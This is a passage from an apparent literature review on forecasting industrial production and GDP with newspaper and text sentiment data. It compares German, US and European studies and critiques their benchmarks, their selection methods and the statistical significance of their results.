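If firms form their opinions from the news, media data might contain the same information as the ifo survey, only earlier. Kholodilin, Kolmer and colleagues (2015), in *Asymmetric Perceptions of the Economy*, looked for this effect by running in-sample Granger tests on the Media Tenor data. The tone of reports on the current situation helped to predict firms' assessment of their current business, but not their expectations. Unexpectedly, better news was followed by slightly worse assessments.

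Ulbricht and colleagues conclude that no other group influences media sentiment. Yet in their regressions for individual topics, past ifo readings helped to predict the tone of reports on the business cycle, but not the reverse. Journalists cover the ifo index every month, which makes this result plausible. Ulbricht and colleagues also suggest that surveys predict better at short horizons because firms know their own order books.

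Each model in their comparison contains only one indicator, so the results show whether news predicts better than ifo, but not whether news improves a forecast that already includes ifo. An indicator ranked 93rd could still improve a forecast based on the top-ranked one. The working-paper version, Kholodilin, Thomas and Ulbricht's *Do Media Data Help to Predict German Industrial Production?* (2014), tested more than 17,000 models with up to three of 48 indicators and called media data "indispensable". The published version dropped the combinations and recommended media data only for longer horizons.

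A later study got a slightly better short-term result from newspaper text. Berger and Wintter (2024), in *Economic forecasting with German newspaper articles*, sorted 346,756 articles from the economic section of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* into 60 topics and built an indicator from seven that seemed to track recessions. They used it to forecast industrial production, measured as a deviation from its 12-month average, one month ahead for 2000–2021. The indicator had a lower error than both a one-lag autoregression and the ifo indices, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.082 against the autoregression and 0.130 against ifo expectations). They re-estimated the topics every year using only past articles, but they seem to have chosen the seven after seeing how the topics behaved up to 2021, which would leak later information into the forecasts.

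Berger and Wintter also say that a single topic, "economic crisis", predicted industrial production best. The test statistics for that topic are significant but have the opposite sign from those for the combined indicator. Unless Berger and Wintter reversed the order of subtraction for that topic, it made the forecasts significantly worse.

*Nowcasting German GDP with Text Data* (Okuneva, Hauber and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network on Media Tenor's human ratings and applied it to 12.4 million articles. Adding the resulting forecasts to those from hard data improved predictions of GDP, most of all in nowcasts. The comparison model had no surveys, so this improvement does not necessarily contradict the result for industrial production.

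### Forecasts from company announcements

Feuerriegel and Gordon used companies' own announcements. Firms listed on the German stock exchange must immediately publish any information that could move their share price. The researchers collected 80,813 of these announcements from July 1996 to April 2016, built their models on the first 60% of the data and tested them on the rest.

They turned the announcements into word frequencies, giving more weight to words that are common in one document but rare in the others. One group of models used these frequencies directly, with methods designed for data with more variables than observations, such as partial least squares. In a second group, the words were first sorted into the six categories of Loughran and McDonald's financial dictionary, including positive, negative, uncertain and legal. In their "semantic path model", each category's score is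 a weighted sum of its words, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the scores. A user can see how much of a forecast comes from legal language, for example.

The benchmark was an autoregression or a random forest that used only past values of industrial production and no surveys. The researchers forecast the level of industrial production, not its growth. The table gives the forecast errors in index points, and its text model is the most accurate one from the main analysis of English announcements.

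| Months ahead | RMSE of benchmark | RMSE with announcements | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.827 | 1.851 | −1.3% | 0.739 |
| 3 | 3.505 | 3.497 | 0.2% | 0.439 |
| 6 | 5.703 | 5.392 | 5.5% | 0.268 |
| 9 | 6.532 | 5.521 | 15.5% | 0.020 |
| 12 | 6.922 | 5.064 | 26.8% | 0.000 |
| 24 | 9.816 | 10.370 | −5.6% | 0.946 |

The pattern resembles the Media Tenor result, with no significant gain at one to three months and a gain of about a quarter at 12 months. Agreement between different texts and methods would normally be good evidence of a real effect.

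However, the selection method favours the text models. For each horizon, the researchers report only the best model of each type, apparently judged by its error in the test itself. Seven methods, three ways of preparing the words and three choices of lags gave 63 candidates in the word-frequency group alone, against four for the benchmark. The best method differs by horizon, and a forecaster in 2010 could not have known which to pick.

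The results are also unstable. Most firms publish in both English and German, yet at 24 months the English announcements made the forecast 5.6% worse and the German ones made it 43% better. For German GDP four quarters ahead, the best text model in the main analysis had more than twice the benchmark's error. It is hard to see why the same announcements should predict factory output a year ahead so well and GDP so badly. At 12 months, announcements improved forecasts of business confidence by 11% but worsened those of inflation and unemployment, though at 24 months they cut the error for unemployment by a third.

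The two studies also share much of their test period. If Feuerriegel and Gordon split the months in the stated proportion, their test began in spring 2008 and their first 12-month-ahead forecasts were for spring 2009, near the bottom of the slump. Their gain 12 months ahead would come largely from the recovery, which is also part of the period that contributes most to the errors in the Media Tenor test.

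## Newspaper text and United States activity

In Germany, media indices did best when forecasting 10 to 12 months ahead, but the benchmark was an autoregression that most other indicators also beat. Studies of the United States can use a harder test based on FRED-MD, a free panel of more than 100 monthly series on output, jobs, hours, housing, orders, credit, interest rates, prices and shares. Michael McCracken and Serena Ng described it in 2016, and it has become the standard dataset for US forecasting studies. Its vintages go back to August 1999, so a test can use the figures that forecasters had at the time.

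### Nearly 5,000 sentiment series

Ardia, Bluteau and Boudt (2019), in *Questioning the news about economic growth*, tested whether newspapers improve forecasts of US industrial production that already use this panel. They collected 338,408 articles published from 1994 to 2016 in 18 American newspapers, including the *New York Times*, *USA Today* and many regional papers. Each article had at least 200 words and dealt mainly with the United States and with at least one of 44 economic topics. The researchers chose these topics by hand from the labels in the LexisNexis archive. Over the 23 years, "prices" has 49,207 articles, "manufacturing output" has 4,924, or about 18 a month, and "business confidence" has only 75.

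Most studies choose one word list and one way of averaging over time. Ardia and his co-authors computed many versions and used the data to choose among them. For each article, they subtracted the share of negative words from the share of positive ones, using seven word lists that range from 190 to more than 23,000 words. They averaged the scores for each topic and day across all the newspapers, so no newspaper has its own weight.

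They then combined the latest 180 days of scores using 16 different weightings. One puts half the weight on the most recent 17 days, another puts half on the oldest 17 days, and a third weights all days equally. Seven word lists, 44 topics and 16 weightings give 4,928 sentiment series.

The researchers fitted each model to only 60 months of data, which is far too few for an ordinary regression with that many predictors. They used an elastic net, which chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

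(1/T) Σₜ (yₜ − a − Σⱼ θⱼzⱼₜ)² + λ [ρ Σⱼ|θⱼ| + (1 − ρ) Σⱼθⱼ²]

The first term is the mean squared error over T months, where y is output growth and the z's are the predictors, rescaled to have the same mean and variance. The second term penalizes large coefficients. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how it is divided between the coefficients' absolute values and their squares.

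The absolute values in the elastic net's penalty remove weak predictors. Suppose a predictor is uncorrelated with the others and ordinary regression gives it a positive coefficient c. The elastic net changes that coefficient to (c − λρ/2) / (1 + λ(1 − ρ)), or to zero if c is smaller than λρ/2. With λ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, a coefficient of 0.50 shrinks to 0.33, and one of 0.08 becomes zero.

The squared term in the penalty matters when two predictors are nearly identical, as often happens when the same topic is scored with two word lists. Suppose two identical series need a combined coefficient of 1. The sum of absolute values is 1 however the coefficient is divided between them, but the sum of squares is 1 if one series gets all of it and only 0.5 if they share it equally. The elastic net therefore spreads the weight over both. When ρ = 1 the method is the lasso, which tends to keep one of two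 near-duplicates almost arbitrarily and may switch to the other a month later. Ridge regression, the case where ρ = 0, shrinks every coefficient but drops none.

The benchmark was an elastic net without the sentiment series. It used past output growth, the FRED-MD vintage for each date, 16 financial measures, an index of expected share-price volatility, the Economic Policy Uncertainty index and six Conference Board indices, including consumer confidence. FRED-MD then included the Institute for Supply Management's factory survey. A second benchmark compressed all these indicators into a few factors. This was a much harder test than in the GDELT studies of industrial production, whose benchmark included only lagged output, oil and shipping costs.

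Ardia and his co-authors forecast growth over the next 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They used the Diebold-Mariano test with simulated critical values because the larger model contains the benchmark. The table shows where the gains from news were significant at the 5% level.

| Test period | Horizons with a significant gain |
|---|---|
| Whole test, 2001–2016 | 9 and 12 months |
| Before the financial crisis, to June 2007 | 12 months |
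| Crisis, July 2007 to December 2009 | 6 and 9 months, in RMSE but not in mean absolute error |
| After the crisis, 2010–2016 | 9 and 12 months |

Across the whole test, adding news did not improve forecasts one, three or six months ahead. The one-month forecast is for growth in the following month, so it isn't quite a nowcast, but a nowcaster would have more official data and less need of newspapers.

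The result at 12 months is more convincing than the German one. The benchmark included surveys, and the gain appeared both before and after the crisis, so it doesn't depend on one recession. However, the 12-month forecasts overlap and cover only 14 separate years, and there was no significant gain at that horizon during the crisis.

Ardia and colleagues attribute the pattern to the time sentiment takes to affect spending, investment and production. Their breakdown of the forecasts makes this explanation less certain. If sentiment affected output by a stable route, the same kinds of news would probably have mattered throughout, but the topics that contributed most to the 12-month forecasts changed. Before the crisis they were articles about output, during it articles about economic surveys and confidence, and after it articles about prices and interest rates. The survey and confidence topics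 have about 5,450 articles, less than 2% of the collection, and many of those articles report indices that were already in the benchmark.

There are also two reasons to doubt that the failure at short horizons is conclusive. First, sentiment series outnumbered all the other predictors by more than thirty to one, and with only 60 months of data some of them will fit past growth by chance, which could have obscured a useful signal for next month. Second, the researchers found that the time patterns mattered most for accuracy, followed by the topics and then the word lists, but these patterns were designed for gradual effects over half a year. Even the fastest takes about 17 days to accumulate half its weight.

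### Scoring only the words attached to a topic

A tone score for a whole article combines the tone of all its subjects. If a story reported both falling unemployment and trouble at a bank, the score would describe neither. In *Forecasting with Economic News*, Barbaglia and colleagues addressed this with aspect-based sentiment analysis, which scores only the words grammatically connected to a chosen term.

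The study used 6.6 million articles, containing 4.2 billion words, published from 1980 to 2019 in six newspapers: the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, and one daily each from Chicago, Dallas and San Francisco. Three of its six indicators, for the economy, unemployment and inflation, each follow a single word. The other three, for manufacturing, the financial sector and monetary policy, follow lists of terms, such as "factory output" and "industrial production" for manufacturing.

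The scores come from a dictionary of 3,181 words. Barbaglia and his co-authors extended Loughran and McDonald's financial word list with words common in the news articles they analyzed, and 15 people rated each word from −1 to 1 for its tone in economic news. Five of the raters were economists, including the three researchers.

In one of their examples, a newspaper reports that the US "manufacturing sector has carried the brunt of the global economic slowdown". The program scores it in four steps:

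1. It finds the term "manufacturing sector".
2. It identifies "carried" as the verb that goes with the term. The verb is neutral, so its score is 0.
3. It finds the verb's object, "brunt", which has a score of −0.125.
4. It passes this score back through the verb to the manufacturing sector, so the sentence adds −0.125 to that day's manufacturing indicator.

The word "slowdown" adds nothing, because it isn't directly connected to the manufacturing sector. A simple count of negative words would probably have included it.

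When several connected words have scores, the program takes the score of the word closest to the term, multiplies each of the other scores by it, and adds the results to it. For an economy "becoming more vulnerable", if "vulnerable" has a score of −0.5 and "more" has 0.3, the total is −0.5 + (0.3 × −0.5) = −0.65. "More" makes the sentence more negative even though its own score is positive. A negation reverses the sign, and so does a negative term, so a positive word such as "rising" counts as bad news when it is attached to "unemployment".

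The daily indicator is the sum of the sentence scores, not their average, so it reflects the amount of coverage as well as its tone. The financial sector indicator fell to extreme lows in 2008–09 because newspapers wrote a lot about banks, nearly all of it negative. Using six newspapers that cover the whole period avoids the worst effects of a changing set of sources, but the sum still moves towards zero if a newspaper prints fewer stories.

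### A benchmark of activity and financial indices

Barbaglia and colleagues forecast four US variables from 2002 to 2019, using the data vintages available at the time of each forecast. Their benchmark contained past values of the target and three broad indices: the Philadelphia Fed's business conditions index, which combines a small set of weekly, monthly and quarterly series; the Chicago Fed's National Activity Index, which summarises 85 monthly series; and the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which summarises 105 financial series. They added six sentiment indicators to this benchmark one at a time, then averaged the resulting forecasts. In a separate model, they used the lasso to select from all the indicators.

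Two of the benchmark's indices were introduced after the test period began in 2002: the business conditions index, which dates from 2009, and the financial conditions index. The benchmark therefore included indices that forecasters did not have in the early years, which probably made it harder to beat.

The forecast dates ranged from about four months before each official release, or four quarters for GDP, to shortly before it. The p-values below come from a one-sided test that covers all these horizons jointly. A low value is evidence that adding sentiment improved the forecasts, and a value near 1 suggests that it made them worse.

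| Sentiment added to the benchmark | Industrial production | Payroll employment | GDP | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six forecasts | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.020 |
| Economy | 0.831 | 0.008 | 0.646 | 0.801 |
| Manufacturing | 0.035 | 0.177 | 0.990 | 0.365 |
| Unemployment | 0.098 | 0.983 | 0.920 | 0.801 |
| Monetary policy | 0.076 | 0.149 | 0.950 | 0.619 |
| Financial sector | 0.980 | 0.180 | 0.923 | 0.030 |
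| Inflation | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.988 | 0.791 |
| Lasso choice among all indicators | 0.987 | 0.051 | 0.675 | 0.987 |

Nine of the 32 p-values are below 0.10, where chance alone would produce about three. The tests aren't independent, but chance would still not normally produce nine. The average of the six forecasts was significantly more accurate than the benchmark for all three monthly variables. This is the most useful result, because a forecaster in 2002 could have used the average without knowing which indicator would turn out best.

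Sentiment about manufacturing helped predict industrial production, as one would hope, but only very slightly. The largest cut in RMSE from any indicator at any horizon was 1.2%. If the typical error were 0.7 percentage point, that would be less than 0.01 point, similar to the American gain from GDELT's emotion scores. The 1.2% may also overstate the gain, because it comes from an appendix that presents it alongside measures of fit and does not label it as out-of-sample.

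The results were most consistent for payroll employment. Sentiment about the economy improved the forecasts, raising the share of variation that the model explained by 2% to 3% at every horizon from one to four months. The largest reduction in RMSE was 2.7%. Surprisingly, sentiment about unemployment did not help predict payroll employment, although it helped somewhat with factory output.

News text reduced the RMSE of GDP forecasts by up to 5.5%, but none of the forecasts was significantly better than the benchmark. The test covers only 72 quarters, against 216 months for the other variables, so it could have detected only a large and consistent improvement. The best fit came about two quarters ahead, and official data released after that reduced the contribution of news.

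Forecast errors for consumer prices also fell by up to 5.5%, and the financial sector indicator was significant here. Sentiment about inflation did not improve the central forecast of inflation. These mismatches between the subject of the news and the variable it predicts are a reason not to read too much into the indicators' names, and some of the successful pairings may be due to chance.

### Recessions and ordinary years

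Five of the six indicators were typically lower in recessions than in expansions, but that doesn't establish that they forecast better in recessions. Barbaglia and colleagues did not report forecast errors separately for recessions and expansions. They compared accuracy in moving windows of about two years and found gains mainly around 2004, in the Great Recession and in 2015–16. In other years, news added little or nothing, and even during these episodes often only one or two indicators helped. Two of the three episodes fell in expansions, so a forecaster can't rely on the start of a recession to decide when to use the news model.

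The researchers also forecast the extremes of the distribution, such as the level that growth should fall below in only one month out of ten. The average of the sentiment forecasts improved this lower limit for industrial production (p = 0.019) and for payrolls (p = 0.003). It also improved the median and the upper limit for both, so news did not help only with bad months. Financial sector sentiment did not improve the central forecast of industrial production, but it gave a more accurate estimate of how often very weak months would occur. That result depends heavily on a single banking crisis, because most of the large falls in the test happened in 2008–09.

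The strongest evidence for scoring only the connected words comes from a comparison with the San Francisco Fed's Daily News Sentiment Index, which measures the tone of whole articles. Forecasts of industrial production were significantly more accurate when they used manufacturing sentiment (p = 0.009) or the average of the six sentiment measures (p = 0.004) than when they used the San Francisco index. The results for payrolls were similar. The monthly correlation between manufacturing sentiment and the San Francisco index is only 0.33, so the two methods measure different things. The comparison is relevant to GDELT because its tone scores also cover whole articles and can't be reassigned to individual terms without the text.

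The dictionary introduces a little hindsight, however, because the raters scored the words after the financial crisis, when a term such as "subprime" had a much worse reputation than in 2005. Newspapers also report the new purchasing managers' survey around the first of each month, whereas the National Activity Index for the same month comes out about 23 days after the month ends, usually a week after industrial production. The benchmark did not include the survey as a separate series, so some of what the sentiment indicators contributed could have come from newspaper reports of it.

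### News topics against the standard panel

Both of those studies added news to other data. In *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020) first tested news alone. They forecast quarterly growth in US GDP, consumption and business investment with one set of models that used only news and another that used only FRED-MD. Industrial production was one of the FRED-MD predictors, but they did not forecast it.

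Their 22.5 million articles came from the Dow Jones Newswires archive, which includes *Wall Street Journal* content, and covered January 1985 to April 2020. A topic model sorted them into 80 topics, and each topic's share of coverage became a monthly series. To keep later information out of the topics, they fitted the model only to articles from 1985–1995 and used those fixed topics to classify later articles.

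This safeguard is strict, but it leaves the topics dated. The most important word in the topic for France is "franc", a currency France no longer uses, and the topic for US politics has "clinton" among its top words. Topics drawn from the news of the early 1990s were used to describe the financial crisis and the first weeks of the pandemic. Ellingsen and his co-authors might have done better by updating the topics each year with past articles only.

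They used the lasso, principal component factors, and a random forest to forecast from each dataset. At the end of each month, they forecast the current quarter and the next two, with a test period of 1996–2020. All predictors and past values came from real-time vintages, but in the main comparison they evaluated the forecasts against the latest revised outcomes.

The table gives RMSE relative to a simple autoregression, using the most accurate of the three methods in each case. Lower is better.

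| Target and forecast date | News, current quarter | FRED-MD, current quarter | News, next quarter | FRED-MD, next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, end of month 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Consumption, end of month 2 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Consumption, end of month 3 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Investment, end of month 1 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Investment, end of month 2 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
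| Investment, end of month 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| GDP, end of month 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GDP, end of month 2 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| GDP, end of month 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

News text predicted consumption more accurately than the panel in seven of the nine combinations of horizon and forecast date, and most of those differences were significant at the 10% level. The two exceptions were the nowcasts from the second and third months, by which time the panel had become at least as accurate. The panel was more accurate for investment in all nine combinations. For GDP, the differences were small and not significant.

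The news topics that mattered most for predicting consumption were personal finance, the bond market and health care, which is plausible because households read about their savings and medical costs. None of the ten most important predictors of investment was a news topic. Most were measures of jobs or hours, including weekly hours in manufacturing, and one was the output of durable materials. Industrial production is closer to these measures than to household spending, so the investment result is probably the better guide to how well news topics would predict industrial production compared with official data.

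News forecasts also varied more between methods than the panel forecasts did. The random forest, which can capture effects that appear only above some threshold, was the best method for news in 85% of cases. Picking the best of three methods after seeing the results favours the dataset with more variable results, so the table may make news look slightly better than it is.

### What combining them gave

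To remove this advantage, Ellingsen and colleagues combined all six forecasts, three from news and three from the panel, using only past accuracy. At each date, they chose the nonnegative weights, summing to one, that would have given the combined forecast the smallest squared errors so far. If the news forecasts had been too high whenever the panel forecasts were too low, the best combination would have given weight to both, even if one was less accurate on its own.

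For forecasts made at the end of a quarter's first month, the news models received more than 70% of the weight for consumption and more than 50% for GDP during most of 2002–2020. For investment, they received more than 20% at one and two quarters ahead. The combined forecasts strengthened the evidence that news helps forecast consumption. For investment, they beat many of the individual panel models, but the best panel model still tended to be more accurate, so news models can receive weight in the combination without improving on the best available forecast.

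Pooling all the predictors in one model led to the same conclusions, with slightly larger errors. The pooled lasso used only about 5% of the news series on average, and rarely kept them for long. A topic such as the Middle East can matter for a few quarters and then lose all connection with the economy, whereas hours worked keep the same meaning.

Replacing the topic shares with tone raised the errors for current-quarter consumption by about 11%, and multiplying the shares by tone also raised them. The researchers used a general psychological word list and scored only one article per topic per day, so the results show that adding a crude measure of tone to topic shares can increase errors, but they are weak evidence against tone in general.

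Professional forecasters were more accurate than the models using either dataset. The Philadelphia Fed surveys them every quarter, around the middle of the second month. For current-quarter GDP, the news models' errors were 35% to 39% larger than those of the average professional forecast, and the panel models' errors were 30% to 40% larger. The models were still less accurate at the end of the third month, with several more weeks of data. For consumption, the news models' errors were 16% to 20% larger, but the difference was not significant and came almost entirely from the Great Recession. Professional forecasters can read newspapers as well as official statistics, so their forecasts may already reflect some of the information in the news.

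### The current month and the next few

The three American studies agree that newspapers add little to forecasts of output over the next month or two once the forecaster has a broad set of other indicators. Ardia and colleagues found no gain for industrial production up to six months ahead. Barbaglia and colleagues found a statistically reliable but very small gain over several horizons taken together, and official releases provided most of the predictive accuracy close to publication. Ellingsen and his co-authors have no monthly target, so their evidence is indirect, but by the end of the quarter's third month the panel of other indicators gave better nowcasts of all three of their variables than newspaper text did.

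The panel nowcasts improved because official figures for the quarter kept arriving. With the lasso, the panel's error for consumption fell by about 20% between the first month and the third, while the news models hardly improved. The news models were therefore most likely to be competitive with the panel at the start of a quarter, before those figures were out.

Differences in how the studies handle business surveys could explain part of the remaining disagreement. Ardia and his co-authors included the Institute for Supply Management's survey in their benchmark and found no value in news at short horizons. Barbaglia and his co-authors did not include the survey separately, and the version of FRED-MD that Ellingsen and colleagues used had a consumer sentiment index but none of the institute's series; both studies found some value in news. The three studies differ in too many other ways to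 confirm this explanation, but rerunning the latter two with the purchasing managers' index added on its release date would be a simple check.

Employment is the main exception to the pattern, since sentiment about the economy helped to predict payrolls one to four months ahead. This helps a forecaster of industrial production only if the sentiment data are available before the hours and payroll figures, which come out in the first week or so of the following month.

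Better source text might also improve forecasts more than better processing of newspapers. In the Federal Reserve's *Manufacturing Sentiment*, forecasts improved with comments from purchasing managers who answer the Institute for Supply Management's survey. The managers described their own orders and deliveries, which reporters usually learn about later, if at all. The measures that worked best used language models that the researchers had trained further for the task.

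## Newspapers when official data are late: the euro area and smaller economies

In the American studies, newspapers came closest to matching official data at the start of a quarter, when few official figures are available. Euro-area forecasters wait longer for such figures, with a month's industrial production taking about 45 days to appear. If news is useful mainly when other data are missing, it should help more in the euro area.

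Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz (2024), in *Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment*, used articles from 15 popular European newspapers to nowcast quarterly GDP growth. They machine-translated the articles into English and computed sentiment scores that update daily. News helped most early in the quarter, before other indicators were available. In the 2021 working paper of the same title (Saiz, Ashwin and Kalamara), the gain came mainly in the first half of the quarter.

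### One quarter, week by week

The table shows what a euro-area forecaster can expect to learn about the fourth quarter of 2026, and when. The publication delays for GDP come from *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, 2024). The European Commission's monthly business and consumer surveys come out after the 20th of the month, at about the same time as the flash purchasing managers' index.

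| Week of the quarter | Date | New information |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 to about 22 October | Newspapers and financial prices only |
| 4 | Late October | First surveys for October |
| 5 | About 30 October | Preliminary GDP for the third quarter |
| 7 | 16 November | Industrial production for September |
| 8 | Late November | First surveys for November |
| 11 | Mid-December | Industrial production for October |
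| 12 | Late December | First surveys for December |
| After the quarter | About 30 January 2027 | Preliminary GDP for the fourth quarter |
| After the quarter | Mid-February 2027 | Second GDP estimate; industrial production for December |

For the first six weeks of a quarter, a forecaster has one round of surveys and no official output figure for that quarter. Hirschbühl, Onorante and Saiz (2021), in *Using machine learning and big data to analyse the business cycle*, an article in the European Central Bank's *Economic Bulletin*, report that the gains from newspaper sentiment typically came in these six weeks. The nowcasts also used the purchasing managers' index, a good survey, so these gains were beyond what that survey provided. The article does not give the size of the gains. It also cites a study in which Google searches were useful for an even shorter period, about four weeks.

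News can become less useful during a quarter even if its quality stays the same. Suppose a nowcast from past data has a typical error of 0.40 percentage point, a news-based estimate has an error of 0.60, and an estimate from each monthly survey has an error of 0.30. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by 1/error², and its error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights.

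| Already in the nowcast | Error without news | Error with news | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 0.400 | 0.333 | 17% |
| Past data and one survey | 0.240 | 0.223 | 7% |
| Past data and two surveys | 0.187 | 0.179 | 5% |

The first survey more than halves the gain. With real data the drop could be steeper, because newspapers report survey results and managers read newspapers, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. But the news estimate should improve as articles accumulate, which would slow the decline.

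### Word lists and models in two crises

The choice of word list mattered a great deal in the ECB's work. Hirschbühl and colleagues compare a list designed for texts about financial stability with VADER, a general-purpose list. Sentiment based on either list was highly correlated with the purchasing managers' index from 2000 to 2019. Sentiment based on the financial list tracked the 2008–09 recession very well but missed the collapse of 2020. Share prices and credit conditions held up after governments and central banks intervened, and the financial sentiment index followed them instead of output.

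Ashwin and colleagues also found that general-purpose measures responded better to unanticipated events than measures with a narrower economic focus. This complicates the usual advice to prefer a specialist word list, because a list made for banking trouble may contain too few of the words newspapers use in an epidemic.

The best forecasting model also varied by period. Ridge regression had the smallest errors in the financial crisis, particularly with the financial list. Neural networks did worst in that crisis and best in the pandemic. Hirschbühl and colleagues suggest that before 2008 the networks had no comparable crisis to learn from. Ordinary linear regression worked well in calm periods.

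These rankings come from very few observations. The comparison used GDP figures as they stood on 24 March 2021, which included only four quarters of 2020, and each plotted error covered a moving window of eight quarters. One quarter as extreme as the second quarter of 2020 can decide the ranking in every window that contains it. A forecaster in January 2020 who relied on the list and model with the best record from the last crisis would have used the financial list and ridge regression, and the financial list would then have missed the slump.

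In 2018 Clément Bortoli, Stéphanie Combes and Thomas Renault published a media sentiment indicator built from more than a million *Le Monde* articles. It made nowcasts of French GDP more accurate than those from an autoregression, with or without the business climate survey. They also tried a penalised regression that chose among individual word frequencies, which was easier but less accurate.

France's national statistics institute, INSEE, already had such an indicator when the pandemic began. According to INSEE (2021), it signalled the collapse from the first days of March 2020, ahead of the usual short-term indicators. It then underestimated the speed of the rebound in late spring and hardly tracked the ups and downs of the autumn. Newspapers were probably still full of bad news about the epidemic while shops and factories were reopening. The indicator was therefore useful mainly for a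 few weeks at the start of the first lockdown.

### Five countries and 27 million articles

Barbaglia and colleagues asked whether news improves forecasts that already use the European Commission's surveys. They took the method they had used for the United States, which scores only the words connected to a chosen term, and extended it to France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK. They used 27 million articles published in 26 newspapers and magazines between January 1995 and September 2020, and translated those that weren't in English.

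They also had to separate news about one country from news about its neighbours. If a French newspaper writes in the same sentence that the French economy is in its worst recession since 1968 and that Italy has entered recession, only the first half counts towards the French indicator, and the score is −0.98, close to the minimum of −1. Text that names no country counts towards the country where the newspaper is published.

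The benchmark's candidate predictors were past GDP, industrial production, consumer prices, unemployment and six survey indices. Including at least three lags of each monthly series gives at least 27 candidates, but only 40 quarters of data were available for estimating the first forecast. The researchers therefore used double lasso to choose among them. One lasso selects the variables that predict GDP, and another selects those that predict the sentiment indicator. The final regression includes every variable that either lasso selected.

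The second selection guards against crediting news sentiment with information already in survey data. If consumer confidence and news sentiment usually move together, an ordinary lasso might keep sentiment and drop confidence as redundant. The double lasso keeps confidence in the regression because it helps to predict sentiment.

The test ran from 2007 to 2019, with forecasts every 15 days from about 16 months before each GDP release to 15 days before it. At some horizons, news cut the mean squared error by more than 20% (about 11% in RMSE), but these large gains mostly came one to four quarters ahead. In France they peaked in the quarter before the one being forecast and shrank quickly afterwards. In Spain, most indicators also became less useful as the release approached. For Germany and the UK, only news about the financial sector ever reduced the squared error by more than 10%.

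This timing is compatible with the ECB result, since in both cases news mattered less as data on the quarter arrived. It also resembles the pattern in the German and American studies, where the clearest gains came in forecasts made many months ahead.

### Industrial production and the other monthly targets

Barbaglia and colleagues also averaged the forecasts from their six sentiment indicators and compared the average with the benchmark. The table gives p-values for two groups of forecast horizons, from the same kind of test as in their American study. Low values are again evidence that news improves the forecasts.

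| Target | Horizons | Germany | Spain | France | Italy | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Nowcasts | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.922 | 0.032 |
| GDP | Longer | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| Industrial production | Short | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.205 | 0.035 |
| Industrial production | Longer | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.090 |
| Unemployment | Short | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.986 | 0.017 |
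| Unemployment | Longer | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.174 |
| Consumer prices | Short | 0.083 | 0.328 | 0.583 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| Consumer prices | Longer | 0.604 | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.039 |

For industrial production, "short" means roughly the last three months before the release. News improved those forecasts in four of the five countries, against a benchmark that included surveys. This is the most favourable result so far for news as a predictor of near-term industrial production. The hand-coded German data, by contrast, did no better than dozens of other indicators at horizons of one to three months.

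The GDP nowcasts include every forecast made less than 165 days before the release, even those made up to about two weeks before the quarter began.

Italy is the exception. In a long test that excluded the pandemic, news did not improve nowcasts of Italian GDP or short-term forecasts of unemployment, and some individual indicators appear to have made them worse. The Joint Research Centre's pandemic nowcasts were much more encouraging, with GDELT most prominent among the best alternative variables in Italy.

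### How much of the gain came from news

For industrial production, the average did far better than the individual indicators. Of the 30 short-horizon results for individual indicators, six had p-values below 0.10, but eight had p-values above 0.95. Sentiment about manufacturing, the obvious candidate, had p-values of 0.987 or higher in all four euro-area countries. It helped only in the UK (0.011), as it had in the United States, so translation might have damaged the indicator elsewhere. However, the British result disappeared at longer horizons and could be a coincidence.

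Averaging forecasts can improve accuracy even when the news adds no information. The six models contain partly different control variables, because the second lasso selects different ones for each sentiment indicator, so averaging partly cancels their estimation errors. If six equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.9, their average has an RMSE about 4% lower than any one of them. The benchmark was a single forecast, so it did not benefit from averaging. In the longer-horizon forecasts of British GDP, the average had a p-value of 0.032, although no individual indicator had one below 0.3. The indicators may have contained complementary information, but separating this from the effect of averaging would require a comparison with an average of several benchmark models.

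Another part of the gain could come from information already in financial data. The benchmark had no interest rates, bond yields or share prices, which forecasters can see every day. Sentiment about monetary policy was among the most useful indicators in Spain and, at longer horizons, in Italy. The dictionary scores "interest" as positive, even in "interest rate", and "increase" raises the score further, so the indicator tends to rise when the central bank raises rates. The regression can correct the odd sign with a negative coefficient, but the indicator may still partly measure the policy rate itself. News about banks in 2011–13 may also have repeated what Spanish and Italian bond yields already showed.

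Also, only some of the historical data were the figures available at the time. The database had past vintages of the monthly series from January 2011 and of GDP from January 2016, so it had GDP vintages for only the last 16 of the 52 test quarters.

The timing of recessions is a more plausible explanation for at least some of the differences between countries than the national concerns the researchers cite, such as German sensitivity to inflation. In Spain, Italy and France, the gains were largely concentrated in recessions, while sentiment about the German economy helped mainly in 2011–13. In the UK, the economy indicator significantly improved forecasts only around 2015, and only at the shortest horizon. The out-of-sample test doesn't support the German inflation example, because inflation sentiment had p-values of 0.643 and 0.631 for German GDP, although it had looked useful in-sample.

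Barbaglia and colleagues report that the indicators also showed the fall in GDP in the second quarter of 2020 and the rebound that followed. But they leave improving performance in such episodes to future work, and propose letting the effect of sentiment grow with the number of articles on a topic. In a linear model, a bad week with ten relevant articles counts the same as one with a thousand if the average tone is the same.

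### Scoring articles in their original language

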